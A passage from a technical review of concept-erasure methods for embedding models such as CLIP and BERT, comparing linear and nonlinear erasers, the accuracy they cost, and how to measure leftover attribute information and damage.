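The baseline for gender is at least 50%, so the network identified gender with at least 87.3% accuracy after an edit designed to hide it from linear probes. The average of 6.4 understates the problem because many of the 40 attributes are rare. For baldness, always answering "no" is right nearly every time, so a probe has almost no room to improve, whether or not the embedding shows baldness.

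Avitan and colleagues fitted the edit on the training images, which leaves no linear rule that could lower the loss on them. Any rule the network learned from those images for predicting gender was therefore nonlinear, and it also worked on new images. Projecting out the two directions of unequal variance made no meaningful difference. The network scored 37.3 points above the baseline before the projection and 37.7 after, a difference of one image in a test set of 300.

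This experiment has limited implications for text-defined projection because it did not measure what a nonlinear probe recovers after one. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, whereas the joint embedding of this CLIP version, ViT-B/32, has 512, so they appear to come from the image encoder just before its final step into the joint embedding. Text prompts cannot be compared with embeddings at that stage. The edit was also fitted to 1,200 labelled images, without using prompts.

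These results give reason to expect that much of the attribute survives when a text-defined direction is removed. *LEACE* equalises the group averages on its training images, while removing a text-defined direction usually leaves part of the difference between them, δ. A neural network can use that remainder along with any nonlinear signal. The text-defined edit would leak less than *LEACE* only if its prompts covered the directions that carry the nonlinear signal. That seems unlikely for gender, where two well-chosen extra directions changed nothing.

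### How nonlinear erasers work

An attribute can remain predictable after a removal method blocks one nonlinear probe. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended linear removal with kernels, which compare embeddings as if they had first been mapped into a space of nonlinear features. The method could stop a chosen nonlinear probe from predicting the attribute, but other nonlinear probes still succeeded. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that such methods remove the attribute linearly within one feature space, so a probe can still find a curved pattern in that space.

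More recent methods try to match the groups' whole distributions. They all require attribute labels for the embeddings, which text-defined projection was meant to avoid.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, the closest method to the projections used with CLIP because its edit is also an orthogonal projection. LEOPARD learns which subspace to keep by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. With the paper's kernel, this distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. In the example with u, it would be large even though the averages agree, so LEOPARD would delete u. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The stronger version removes the mean difference first and then learns the rest.

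Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, instead trains a series of neural networks. Each network lowers the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence between the embedding and the attribute. The criterion sums the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the embedding and of the attribute, and is zero only when the two are independent. Other loss terms reward dependence on the original embedding and, if the user has task labels, on the task. Between networks, the method rearranges the features so that the next network can more easily keep useful information.

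Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the embedding and a decoder network rebuilds it. Their decoder also receives the attribute's true value, so the encoder's output doesn't need to include it. Training penalizes dependence between that output and the attribute, using the same criterion as Obliviator. The output must still contain everything else for the decoder to rebuild the embedding.

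This method comes with a theorem. If the decoder rebuilds the embedding perfectly and the compressed version is independent of the attribute, then no other version that is independent of the attribute keeps more information about the original. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else the embedding encodes. It also assumes that erasure succeeded, so it shows only that nothing useful is lost. Simai and colleagues state that training on a finite sample may not meet these ideal conditions. Probes are still needed to test whether the trained model leaks the attribute.

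### What nonlinear removal costs

The LEOPARD, Obliviator and autoencoder results come from text embeddings. The usual test uses the same kind of biographies as before, with gender as the attribute to remove and 28 professions as the information to keep. The table gives percentage accuracy for BERT embeddings. The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three from Simai and colleagues, who give rounded figures.

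| Embeddings | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without the embedding | 53.5 | 33.5 |
| Unedited | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 of 768 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56 | 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56 | 61 |
| Autoencoder | 56 | 74 |

An orthogonal projection can thus hide gender from a neural network almost completely, but on this data it had to delete 718 of 768 dimensions, which lowered profession accuracy by 26 points. Linear guardedness requires deleting only one dimension. On a set of tweets, removing race with LEOPARD caused a smaller loss, with sentiment accuracy falling from 75.8% to 70.2%. A probe's accuracy on race fell from 88.0% to 57.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so some race information remained.

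The autoencoder's result for BERT is the best in the table, though gender accuracy doesn't quite fall to the baseline. On embeddings from a Llama model, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but a probe still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that in controlled settings, earlier methods either revealed a significant amount about the attribute or lost all the useful information.

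Some loss is unavoidable when the attribute and the task are correlated. If an embedding reveals nothing about gender, any classifier that uses it must give each answer at the same rate for women and men. Suppose that 90% of the women and 10% of the men in a dataset wear lipstick, and that a classifier answers "lipstick" for a share p of each group. It must be wrong about at least |0.9 − p| of the women and |p − 0.1| of the men. These shares add up to at least 0.8, so with equal numbers of women and men, the classifier is right at most 60% of the time. Similarly, if two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each appear over their usual background, a classifier using an embedding that reveals nothing about the background can name the bird correctly at most 55% of the time.

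Professions are less lopsided. Saillenfest and Lemberger report how often a classifier on unedited embeddings predicts each profession for women and for men, and the differences add up to 0.57 over the 28 professions. If the true professions differ by about as much, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least half of that, or 0.285. This puts the ceiling on accuracy at about 86%, above the 80.0% measured before removal. The correlation between gender and profession therefore doesn't by itself force accuracy down to 54%, and the autoencoder's 74% suggests that much of LEOPARD's loss comes from the method.

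Akbari and colleagues found that removing dialect reduced sentiment accuracy more in a skewed sample than in a balanced one. For the skewed sample, they selected tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The Waterbirds training images are even more skewed, at 95%.

### The cost in CLIP

MANCE, by Avitan and colleagues, is the only one of these nonlinear erasers with CLIP results here. It trains a network to predict the attribute, then moves each embedding in the direction that most weakens the prediction. It moves embeddings only along directions in which similar, unedited embeddings already vary, and limits each step to a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. It runs for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eighth round. The fullest version first applies *LEACE* and removes the two directions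 of unequal variance.

After removing each CelebA attribute, Avitan and colleagues measured how well probes could still predict five other attributes, and they limited how far the average accuracy on those five could fall. When they removed gender and checked the five attributes least correlated with it, such as narrow eyes and pale skin, MANCE brought the gender probe down to the baseline while average accuracy on the five fell by no more than one point. When they checked the five most correlated attributes, which include lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard, MANCE could not remove gender even when average accuracy was allowed to fall by five points. The best result within that limit left the gender probe 37.3 points above the baseline, the same as after LEACE alone.

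The absolute correlation between gender and lipstick in CelebA is 0.80, the same as in the example with 90% and 10%. An edit that removed gender would have to make lipstick much harder to predict, so no method could have passed this test if the allowance were small enough. The first test, with unrelated attributes, shows that MANCE does not damage everything in the embedding, while the second shows how much of what CLIP encodes about a face is correlated with gender in this dataset.

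Results at the baseline are less reliable than those above it, because a probe may fail to learn information that is present. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, one of the language models, the network scored the baseline of 53.9% after *LEACE* but 60.6% after a further deletion. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the network must have missed some after *LEACE*. Avitan and colleagues also used test results to choose which round to report, which favours low figures. Both points may help explain why MANCE appears to remove gender from the biographies while lowering profession accuracy by an average of only 1.4 points, far less than the other methods do.

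Zero-shot classification also requires the edited image embeddings to remain comparable with prompts, which text-only tests don't check. LEOPARD and MANCE return vectors with the original number of dimensions. Obliviator's networks produce new features, whose dot products with CLIP's prompt embeddings are meaningless. The same is true of the autoencoder's compressed version, but a user can return to the original space by decoding every face with the same gender value. The decoded embeddings contain no more information about gender than the compressed version did. Whether they would still lie close to the right prompts depends on how accurately the decoder rebuilds CLIP embeddings, and Simai and colleagues tested it only on language models.

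## The case that removal takes useful information with it

A projection deletes everything along the chosen direction. If the direction that separates landbirds from waterbirds runs partly along the background direction, deleting the background direction also deletes part of the difference between the birds. An edit can lose useful information this way whether or not it removes the attribute.

### How overlap shrinks the class signal

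Let c be the unit vector that points from one class to the other, let a be the unit vector for the attribute, and let ρ be their cosine similarity. Projecting a out of c leaves c − ρa, whose length is √(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.6, the class signal shrinks to √0.64 = 0.8 of its original length.

How much removal reduces accuracy depends on the noise. Suppose two equally common classes have centres at c and −c, and their embeddings are normally distributed around these centres with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Before removal, the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

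| Cosine between class and attribute | Class signal left | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 97.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 94.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 88.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 80.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 73.4% |

A small overlap causes almost no loss, but the loss grows quickly once the cosine passes about 0.6. When an edit removes several directions, ρ is the cosine between c and the closest vector in the deleted subspace. Adding a prompt can raise this cosine but never lower it, so a longer list of prompts reduces leakage but risks more damage.

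The similarities that Chuang and colleagues measured on Waterbirds give a rough idea of the overlap in CLIP. Subtracting one bird prompt's embedding from the other, and doing the same for the two background prompts, gives two difference vectors with a dot product of 0.14. The cosine between these vectors is 0.7 if the prompts in each pair have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and 0.35 if they have a cosine similarity of 0.8. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore plausible, though these figures don't establish it.

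### How a trained probe borrows class features

The deleted direction can overlap with the class even if the embedding keeps class and attribute apart. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied the procedure that Zhao and colleagues later used on CLIP: train a linear probe for the attribute, delete the direction it uses, and repeat. Their theorem makes three assumptions, the first two of which favour the procedure:

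- Some coordinates of the embedding contain only class features, and the others contain only attribute features.
- The attribute features alone predict the attribute perfectly, with a flat boundary.
- Class and attribute are correlated in the hardest cases. Among the points closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only attribute features, the class features also predict the attribute.

The theorem also assumes that training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Under these conditions, the probe always gives some weight to class features, even though it could be perfectly accurate without them.

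A small example shows why a probe may use the attribute even when the class coordinate is enough. Let the first coordinate be the attribute and the second the class. In most examples the two agree, at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). In a few they disagree and the class is more pronounced, at (1, −2) or (−1, 2). A probe that uses only the class coordinate makes no mistakes and has a margin of 1. A probe with weights (1, 2) also makes no mistakes, but its margin is 3/√5, or about 1.34, so training that maximizes the margin favors it. Using the attribute tilts the boundary away from the common examples, which were closest to it, and towards the rare ones, which were farther away.

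Projecting out the direction (1, 2) moves (1, 1) to (0.4, −0.2) and (1, −2) to (1.6, −0.8). The two examples had the same class coordinate, the first one, before the edit, but now that coordinate depends on the attribute. An example at (1, 3), with the same class and a stronger attribute, moves to (−0.4, 0.2). A frozen classifier that uses only the class coordinate now misclassifies this example, although the attribute had no influence on the classifier before the edit.

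Further rounds can't undo this mixing, because a projection has no inverse. Kumar and colleagues also prove that each round shortens the embeddings as long as the new probe finds a new direction. Enough rounds can therefore erase everything, as expected, since deleting 512 independent directions from a 512-dimensional embedding leaves nothing. How early the class features disappear matters more. As the attribute's own features weaken, later probes are more likely to use features that merely correlate with it. When Zhao and colleagues removed age from CLIP, the last five of the ten deletions barely affected age but caused most of the damage to gender and race, which fits this account.

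### Removal from classifiers that never used the attribute

Kumar and colleagues tested the theorem's predictions on the language model RoBERTa with three tasks. The first was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". The second was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the attribute. The third was to predict a tweet's sentiment, with race as the attribute.

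For each task, they trained the classifier only on examples that shared one value of the attribute, so that it could not learn to rely on the attribute. Removing the attribute should therefore not have changed the classifier's accuracy. They ran the removal on datasets with different values of κ, the share of examples in which class and attribute agree. At κ = 0.5, the two are uncorrelated.

For every κ above 0.5, the frozen classifier eventually fell to chance on the contradiction task and below 60% on both tweet tasks, but this did not happen at κ = 0.5.

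A synthetic task showed the mixing directly. The classifier had to detect number words in sentences, and sentences with number words were also longer. At κ = 0.8, length did not affect the classifier before removal began, but by the time accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%. A user who stopped there to preserve accuracy would have kept a classifier that relied on length more than the original did.

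Refitting the classifier after each round reduced the drop in accuracy, but the drop still exceeded 20% at κ above 0.8 on the synthetic, contradiction and sentiment tasks. On the real datasets, each refit used only one pass through the data, which may not have been enough to find the best classifier, so the embeddings may have lost less information than the drop suggests. The embeddings also did not shrink to zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that they still contained other features, which were unrelated to the attribute and so of no use to the probes.

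These experiments are a harsher test than most uses of CLIP would be. At κ = 0.5, the probe predicted the attribute no better than chance, so it could detect no attribute information in the embeddings. In the correlated datasets, it could therefore detect little except the class. CLIP, in contrast, encodes gender and background strongly.

Some of the collapse also follows from the goal of removing all information about the attribute. By the same calculation as for lipstick and gender, if two classes are equally common and κ is 0.8, a classifier whose embeddings contain no information about the attribute can be right at most 70% of the time on that data. This limit applies however good the probe is, but fitting and testing on balanced data would change it.

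Text-defined removal doesn't use a probe, so the proof doesn't cover it. The direction can still contain information about the class, because CLIP learned what "ocean" means from captions in which oceans and seabirds often appear together. A user can rebalance a small labelled dataset, but not the 400 million image-text pairs CLIP was trained on.

### What removing gender did to CLIP

Zhang and colleagues applied Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection to four versions of CLIP. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and gender balance in image search, using the same skew score as Chuang and colleagues, where zero means an even split. UTKFace is a second collection of labelled faces.

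| Before → after removing gender | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Skew on FairFace | Skew on UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.39 → 60.37 | 0.138 → 0.094 | 0.066 → 0.089 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.31 → 65.07 | 0.218 → 0.161 | 0.114 → 0.179 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.55 → 73.24 | 0.185 → 0.191 | 0.066 → 0.113 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 → 77.53 | 0.193 → 0.172 | 0.127 → 0.110 |

Accuracy fell for every version, by 3.24 points for ViT-B/16 but only 0.42 for ViT-H/14, the largest model. Removing age lowered accuracy by between 0.84 and 2.32 points.

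The benefit was less consistent. For ViT-B/16, the more common gender's share of the search results fell from about 62% to 59% on FairFace but rose from about 56% to 60% on UTKFace. The edit was the same, so an improvement on one collection of photographs may not carry over to another. However, a second measure on UTKFace, which averages the imbalance instead of recording the largest one, fell from 0.080 to 0.062.

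Chuang and colleagues' method edits only the text, so the images lost no information. But zero-shot classification with the edited prompts became less accurate.

### Whether misalignment explains the loss

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to misalignment, which they expect when only the image or only the text embeddings are edited. To compare the biases in images and text, they ran association tests, which measure, for example, whether "male" is closer to "career" and "female" to "family" than the other way round. The image embeddings showed a statistically significant link between men and careers. In the text embeddings, the significant biases concerned race and a choice between science and the liberal arts. The text embeddings linked men with the liberal arts, contrary to the usual stereotype, while the image embeddings showed a weak, non-significant link between men and science.

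Their remedy edits both the image and the text embeddings. A small network, trained on top of a frozen CLIP, estimates the biased part of each embedding, which the method then subtracts. One part of the training loss encourages similar estimates for a picture and its caption. The other swaps words such as "male" and "female" at random and requires the edited embeddings to keep their original similarities to the other modality. The training uses face photographs labelled with the attribute.

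For ViT-B/16, the method lowered the gender skew from 0.218 to 0.080 on FairFace and from 0.114 to 0.040 on UTKFace, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 68.31% to 68.05%. For ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.15 points, but the UTKFace skew rose slightly, from 0.066 to 0.069.

These results show that much of the drop in accuracy is avoidable, but they only weakly support the diagnosis. When Zhang and colleagues removed the loss term that aligns the two biases, accuracy after gender removal was still 67.84%. Alignment therefore accounts for 0.21 of the roughly 3 percentage points between their method and Chuang and colleagues'. It mattered more for fairness. Without it, the age skew on FairFace was 0.691, worse than unedited CLIP's 0.657, while the full method reached 0.608.

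Even without the alignment term, the network edits both the image and text embeddings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing only one. Misalignment can't explain a loss from plain orthogonal projection, but it could contribute to a loss from the calibrated matrix. A direct test would be to apply that matrix to the images too and check whether accuracy recovers.

Overlap between class content and gender directions is at least as good an explanation. A projection deletes any class content that lies along a gender direction, whereas training a network to preserve the original similarities protects it.

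### Whether the losses are drastic

Zhang and colleagues call the drop in accuracy "drastic". Accuracy fell by 3.24 points for ViT-B/16, which means about 10% more errors than before, and by 0.42 points for ViT-H/14, which means about 2% more.

In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) deleted directions from CLIP and measured how often the right ImageNet class was among the model's top five predictions. Deleting 21 of ViT-B/16's 512 directions at random lowered this figure from 88.5% to 87.9%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, removing gender lowered it from 91.83% to 89.38%. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but removing this one attribute lowered accuracy about four times as much as deleting 21 random directions. For ViT-L/14, removing gender lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, less than the 1.9 points lost when 164 of 768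 directions were deleted at random.

Grzywaczewski and colleagues also deleted the 164 directions of ViT-L/14 along which embeddings vary least, and top-five accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The drop in accuracy therefore depends much more on which directions an edit removes than on how many.

"Drastic" is too strong for an average loss of three points and plainly wrong for a loss of 0.42, though it does fit the collapse to chance in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. A stronger criticism of the CLIP results is that removal did little to improve gender balance relative to the accuracy lost. ViT-B/16 lost three points of accuracy, while its gender balance shifted from 62% to 59% on one dataset and worsened on another.

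Accuracy can also fall by more on some classes than it does on average. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and if the whole 3.24-point loss fell on 50 of them, accuracy on those 50 would drop by about 65 points.

Some removals improve accuracy. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) describes splitting ViT-B/32 embeddings into 50 components and removing those that text descriptions linked to the background. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6% and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank by 17.8%. If both figures are percentage points, average accuracy also rose by about five points. The benefit of removing misleading background information outweighed any loss of information about the birds.

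### When the loss is the purpose

Defenders of removal can reply that users sometimes want lower accuracy. A classifier that recognises waterbirds partly by the water should do worse on waterbirds over water once it loses that cue.

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) used CelebA to train one network to detect lipstick from a photograph plus a label for earrings, and another to detect it from the photograph alone. Withholding the label leaves the photograph intact, so the change in accuracy cannot come from damaged image features.

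| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Accuracy fell in the two groups where earrings were a reliable cue and rose in the two where they were misleading. Removing the intended information should produce this pattern. If accuracy falls in every group, the edit has probably damaged something else.

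This pattern does not rule out damage, however, because a rise in worst-group accuracy can conceal it. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, if each embedding also contains a or −a for its background, the unedited classifier is right 99.9% of the time when the background matches the class and 78.8% when it doesn't. After projection, both figures are 94.5%. If the class and attribute directions had been perpendicular, both would have been 97.7%. On matching backgrounds, 2.2 points of the 5.4-point loss therefore come from losing the cue and 3.2 from damage to the class signal. On mismatched backgrounds, accuracy rises by 15.7 points despite the same 3.2 points of damage.

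Training a linear classifier to tell apart birds photographed over similar land, before and after the projection, separates the loss of useful information from the loss of background cues. The background is the same for every bird, so it can't help the classifier, and any loss of accuracy must have another cause. In the example, accuracy would fall from 97.7% to 94.5%, so the damage would be 3.2 percentage points.

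The test needs a refitted classifier, because a frozen one can fail just from the change in coordinates. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections delete the same subspace, linear classifiers refitted after each make identical predictions, even if one projection is orthogonal and the other oblique. The result requires a loss function with a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights. Under those conditions, a refitted classifier's drop in accuracy depends only on what the projection deleted, and any further drop in the frozen classifier's accuracy comes from the mismatch between its weights and the new coordinates.

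The refit also needs plenty of data. Khani and Liang show that removing a feature can hurt a classifier even if the feature adds no information. Suppose the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, the spurious feature s is z₁ + 2z₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. With s available, the smallest weights that fit this example are 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which give the correct formula. Without s, the smallest weights give 2z₁ and ignore z₂. The second model is worse, although z₁ and z₂ still determine the target. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

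The reply that the loss is intended explains little of the ImageNet results. Gender may help to identify a few of the classes, such as lipstick and bow tie, but most are animals and objects, and removing gender should not make a classifier worse at recognising them.

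## How to measure what is left and what is lost

A probe can predict the background of an image using only information about the bird. If 80% of the birds in a dataset appear over their usual background, a probe could predict the background 80% of the time from an embedding that identified every bird and contained nothing about backgrounds. Kumar and colleagues observed this in language models that they trained to hide an attribute, where the probe's accuracy stopped falling near κ, the share of examples in which class and attribute agree. An accuracy of κ shows neither that the attribute remains nor that it is gone, because the probe could be using the attribute, the class or both.

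The attribute should therefore be equally common in every class of the probe's data. The Waterbirds test set meets this condition, so researchers can train probes on one part of it and test them on another. The training set is much less suitable because cutting its four groups to the size of the smallest leaves 224 images. That is fewer than the dimensions of a CLIP embedding, so a linear probe can usually fit any labels. Kumar and colleagues instead train the probe on a single class. If every image shows a waterbird, the probe can't use the type of bird to predict the background.

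Balancing works only for labelled properties. For example, a gender probe on a dataset with equal numbers of blond women and blond men can still use lipstick to predict gender.

### Training new probes

The probe must be trained on the edited embeddings, because a probe trained before the edit can fail on them even if they still contain the attribute. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives an example in which an embedding stores the attribute y twice, as (y, y), and the old probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. Jiang also deleted probe directions from small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. In 58 of 60 cases, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

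To measure leakage, divide the balanced images into training, validation and test sets, and apply the same projection to all three. Keep pictures of the same person in one set, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising faces. Then:

1. Train a logistic regression to predict the attribute.
2. Train small neural networks, and add units and layers until validation accuracy stops rising.
3. Choose the probe with the highest validation accuracy and run it once on the test set.
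4. Repeat the steps with the unedited embeddings, and again with the training labels shuffled.

The unedited embeddings show how well probes could predict the attribute before removal. The shuffled labels show what the same procedure scores when there is nothing to learn. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IsoAct*, combine the results into one score:

D = 1 − |M − N| / |O − N|

Here M is the probe's accuracy after the edit, O is its accuracy on the unedited embeddings, and N is its accuracy with shuffled labels. If O is 95%, N is 50% and M is 59%, then D is 0.8. An M of 41% also gives 0.8, which is sensible because swapping a two-way probe's answers turns 41% accuracy into 59%. Park and colleagues average D with the same score for macro-F1, which weights all groups equally. They used linear probes and note that a good score doesn't establish complete removal.

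If balancing would leave too few images, the researcher can shuffle the attribute labels only within each class. This keeps the correlation between class and attribute, so N measures how well a probe can predict the attribute from the class alone.

Small differences from N may be due to chance. With 1,500 test images, the number Park and colleagues used for FairFace, guessing between two equally common answers gives an accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A score of 51% is therefore consistent with guessing, while 55% is strong evidence of a leak. With 300 images, the standard deviation is 2.9 points, and 55% could easily be luck.

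Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) warns that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Its control tasks give every word a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. It favours probes that do much better on the real task than on the random one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this favours simple probes, which are more likely to misjudge what a model has learned. The case for powerful probes is stronger when measuring leakage, because someone who wants to recover the attribute will use the best probe available, and memorising the training images doesn't help with pictures of new people. Any probe's result is only a lower limit on the leakage, because a better probe may exist.

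The last step is to repeat the test on a different collection of images. Training new probes there shows whether the edit also works on other pictures. Running the old probes there without retraining shows whether someone could exploit the leak without labels for the new collection. A low score from the old probes may only mean that they transfer poorly, so the unedited embeddings need the same test. In image search, Zhang and colleagues' trained method lowered gender skew by 63% on FairFace, the collection it had learned from, but by only 7% on FACET, a collection of full-body photographs.

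### Measuring how hard the attribute is to find

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more data or a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that accounts for these differences. Applied to image embeddings, it is the number of bits needed to send every image's attribute label to a receiver who has only the embeddings. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

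The receiver also needs the probe, and the simplest way to account for this is the online code. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block held 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total. The code length is

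L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of values the attribute can take, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, take 1,000 images and an attribute with two values. Suppose with one embedding the probe gives each value a probability of 0.5 for the first 100 labels, and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. The code is 100 + 900 × 0.152 ≈ 237 bits long. With another embedding, the probe needs 500 labels to reach 0.9, and the code is 500 + 500 × 0.152 = 576 bits long. The final accuracy is the same, but the attribute is much easier to find in the first embedding.

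Voita and Titov compared real part-of-speech tags with random ones, using embeddings from the language model ELMo. In the top layer, a probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and 89.4% on the random ones, and the code lengths were 115 kilobits for the real tags and 717 for the random ones. In the bottom layer, the probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173).

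After an edit, a longer code means that the attribute is harder to find. Comparing methods by description length instead of probe accuracy can change which one looks best. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with FaRM, an earlier nonlinear eraser, on the biographies. A probe predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy after FaRM and 54.1% after the version of LEOPARD that kept 50 dimensions, so LEOPARD did better on accuracy. But FaRM did better on description length, with a code of 237 kilobits compared with 194 for LEOPARD.

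A long code can also come from a badly trained probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger's tweet dataset has 176,000 tweets, each with one of two race labels, so sending every label without a probe would take 176 kilobits. After removal, they report code lengths between 309 and 336 kilobits. The probes must have assigned high probability to the wrong label for many tweets, probably because they overfitted the small early blocks. Once a code is longer than it would be without a probe, extra length is not evidence of better removal.

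### Testing for damage

To test for damage, the researcher first measures class accuracy separately for each group on balanced images, using both a frozen classifier and one refitted to the edited embeddings. For CLIP, the frozen classifier can be the original class prompts or a linear classifier trained on the unedited embeddings. Holstege and colleagues showed that the refitted classifier's loss reflects what the edit deleted, while a frozen classifier can also fail because its weights no longer fit the embeddings. Their result assumes no penalty on large weights, so any penalty should be weak or retuned after each edit.

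Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score measures how far a classifier still relies on the attribute:

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on the groups where class and attribute disagree. A* is the accuracy on those groups of a classifier trained on a single value of the attribute, as in the removal experiments. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, ψ is 0.25. The score measures how much the classifier uses the attribute, so it can be zero while the embeddings still reveal the attribute.

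The researcher next tests the non-target attributes. After removing gender, for example, the researcher trains new probes for age and race. The data should contain equal shares of women and men at every age. Otherwise, the age probe trained before the removal may have relied on gender, and some of the drop in accuracy would be an intended result of removing it.

Finally, unrelated tasks can reveal unexpected damage. Besides ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues use a retrieval test on 1,000 captioned Flickr photographs. They measure recall at 5, which is how often the right match is among the top five results. For ViT-B/16, removing gender with the calibrated projection lowered recall from 96.4% to 94.3% when CLIP searched for the caption of a picture, in line with the loss on ImageNet. But recall rose from 85.5% to 86.1% when CLIP searched for the picture that matched a caption, so testing only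 that kind of search would have missed the damage.

General measures of distortion can't replace such tasks. Saillenfest and Lemberger calculate how many of each embedding's nearest neighbours remain neighbours after the edit. On word vectors, a version of LEOPARD kept 75% of the neighbours and FaRM kept 67%, but the correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.45 with LEOPARD and only to 0.57 with FaRM.

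### Removing random directions for comparison

Deleting a direction can hurt a classifier whatever the direction encodes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore compared each edit with deleting the same number of random directions. When they deleted from BERT 585 directions that encoded detailed parts of speech, its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting 585 random directions lowered it only to 56.5%. Much of the damage therefore depended on which directions they deleted.

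The comparison with random deletions becomes unreliable when an edit deletes most of the embedding. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with 765 directions deleted from BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy was 14.6% after the targeted deletions and 4.9% after the random ones, which reversed the earlier result. Deleting 45 directions based on group means left accuracy at 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for 45 random directions. Text-defined edits usually delete few directions (eight on Waterbirds), so the control suits them well.

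A single random draw isn't enough for the control. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results varied so much between draws that a single draw could, by chance, support a false conclusion. The researcher should repeat the control with many draws and report the spread of the results.

Random directions may also be too mild a comparison. In a 512-dimensional embedding, deleting eight random directions removes 1.6% of the squared length on average, and deleting eight directions defined by prompts may remove much more. Jiang therefore adds a control with random directions along which the embeddings vary as much as along the deleted text-defined direction, to within 20%.

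Elazar and colleagues use another control to test whether an edit removed more than the intended property. They give the model the deleted property's true value as an extra input and retrain the later layers. For detailed parts of speech, this raised accuracy from 12.3% to 92.7%, close to the original accuracy. For grammatical relations between words, it raised accuracy from 7.1% to only 73.8%, so that edit had also destroyed other information. With CLIP, a researcher could retrain a bird classifier on the edited embeddings with the background label as an extra input. The classifier on the unedited embeddings should get the label too, because the extra input and training can raise accuracy on their own.

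### Fairness of decisions and rankings

The demographic parity gap measures how differently a classifier treats two groups. For each possible answer, it takes the share of each group that receives that answer and computes the difference:

gap = (1/K) Σ |P(answer y | group A) − P(answer y | group B)|

where K is the number of possible answers. Simai and colleagues average the differences in this way, while Saillenfest and Lemberger add them up. The total of 0.57 that they report for 28 professions is an average of only 0.02, so the two papers' figures are not comparable without conversion.

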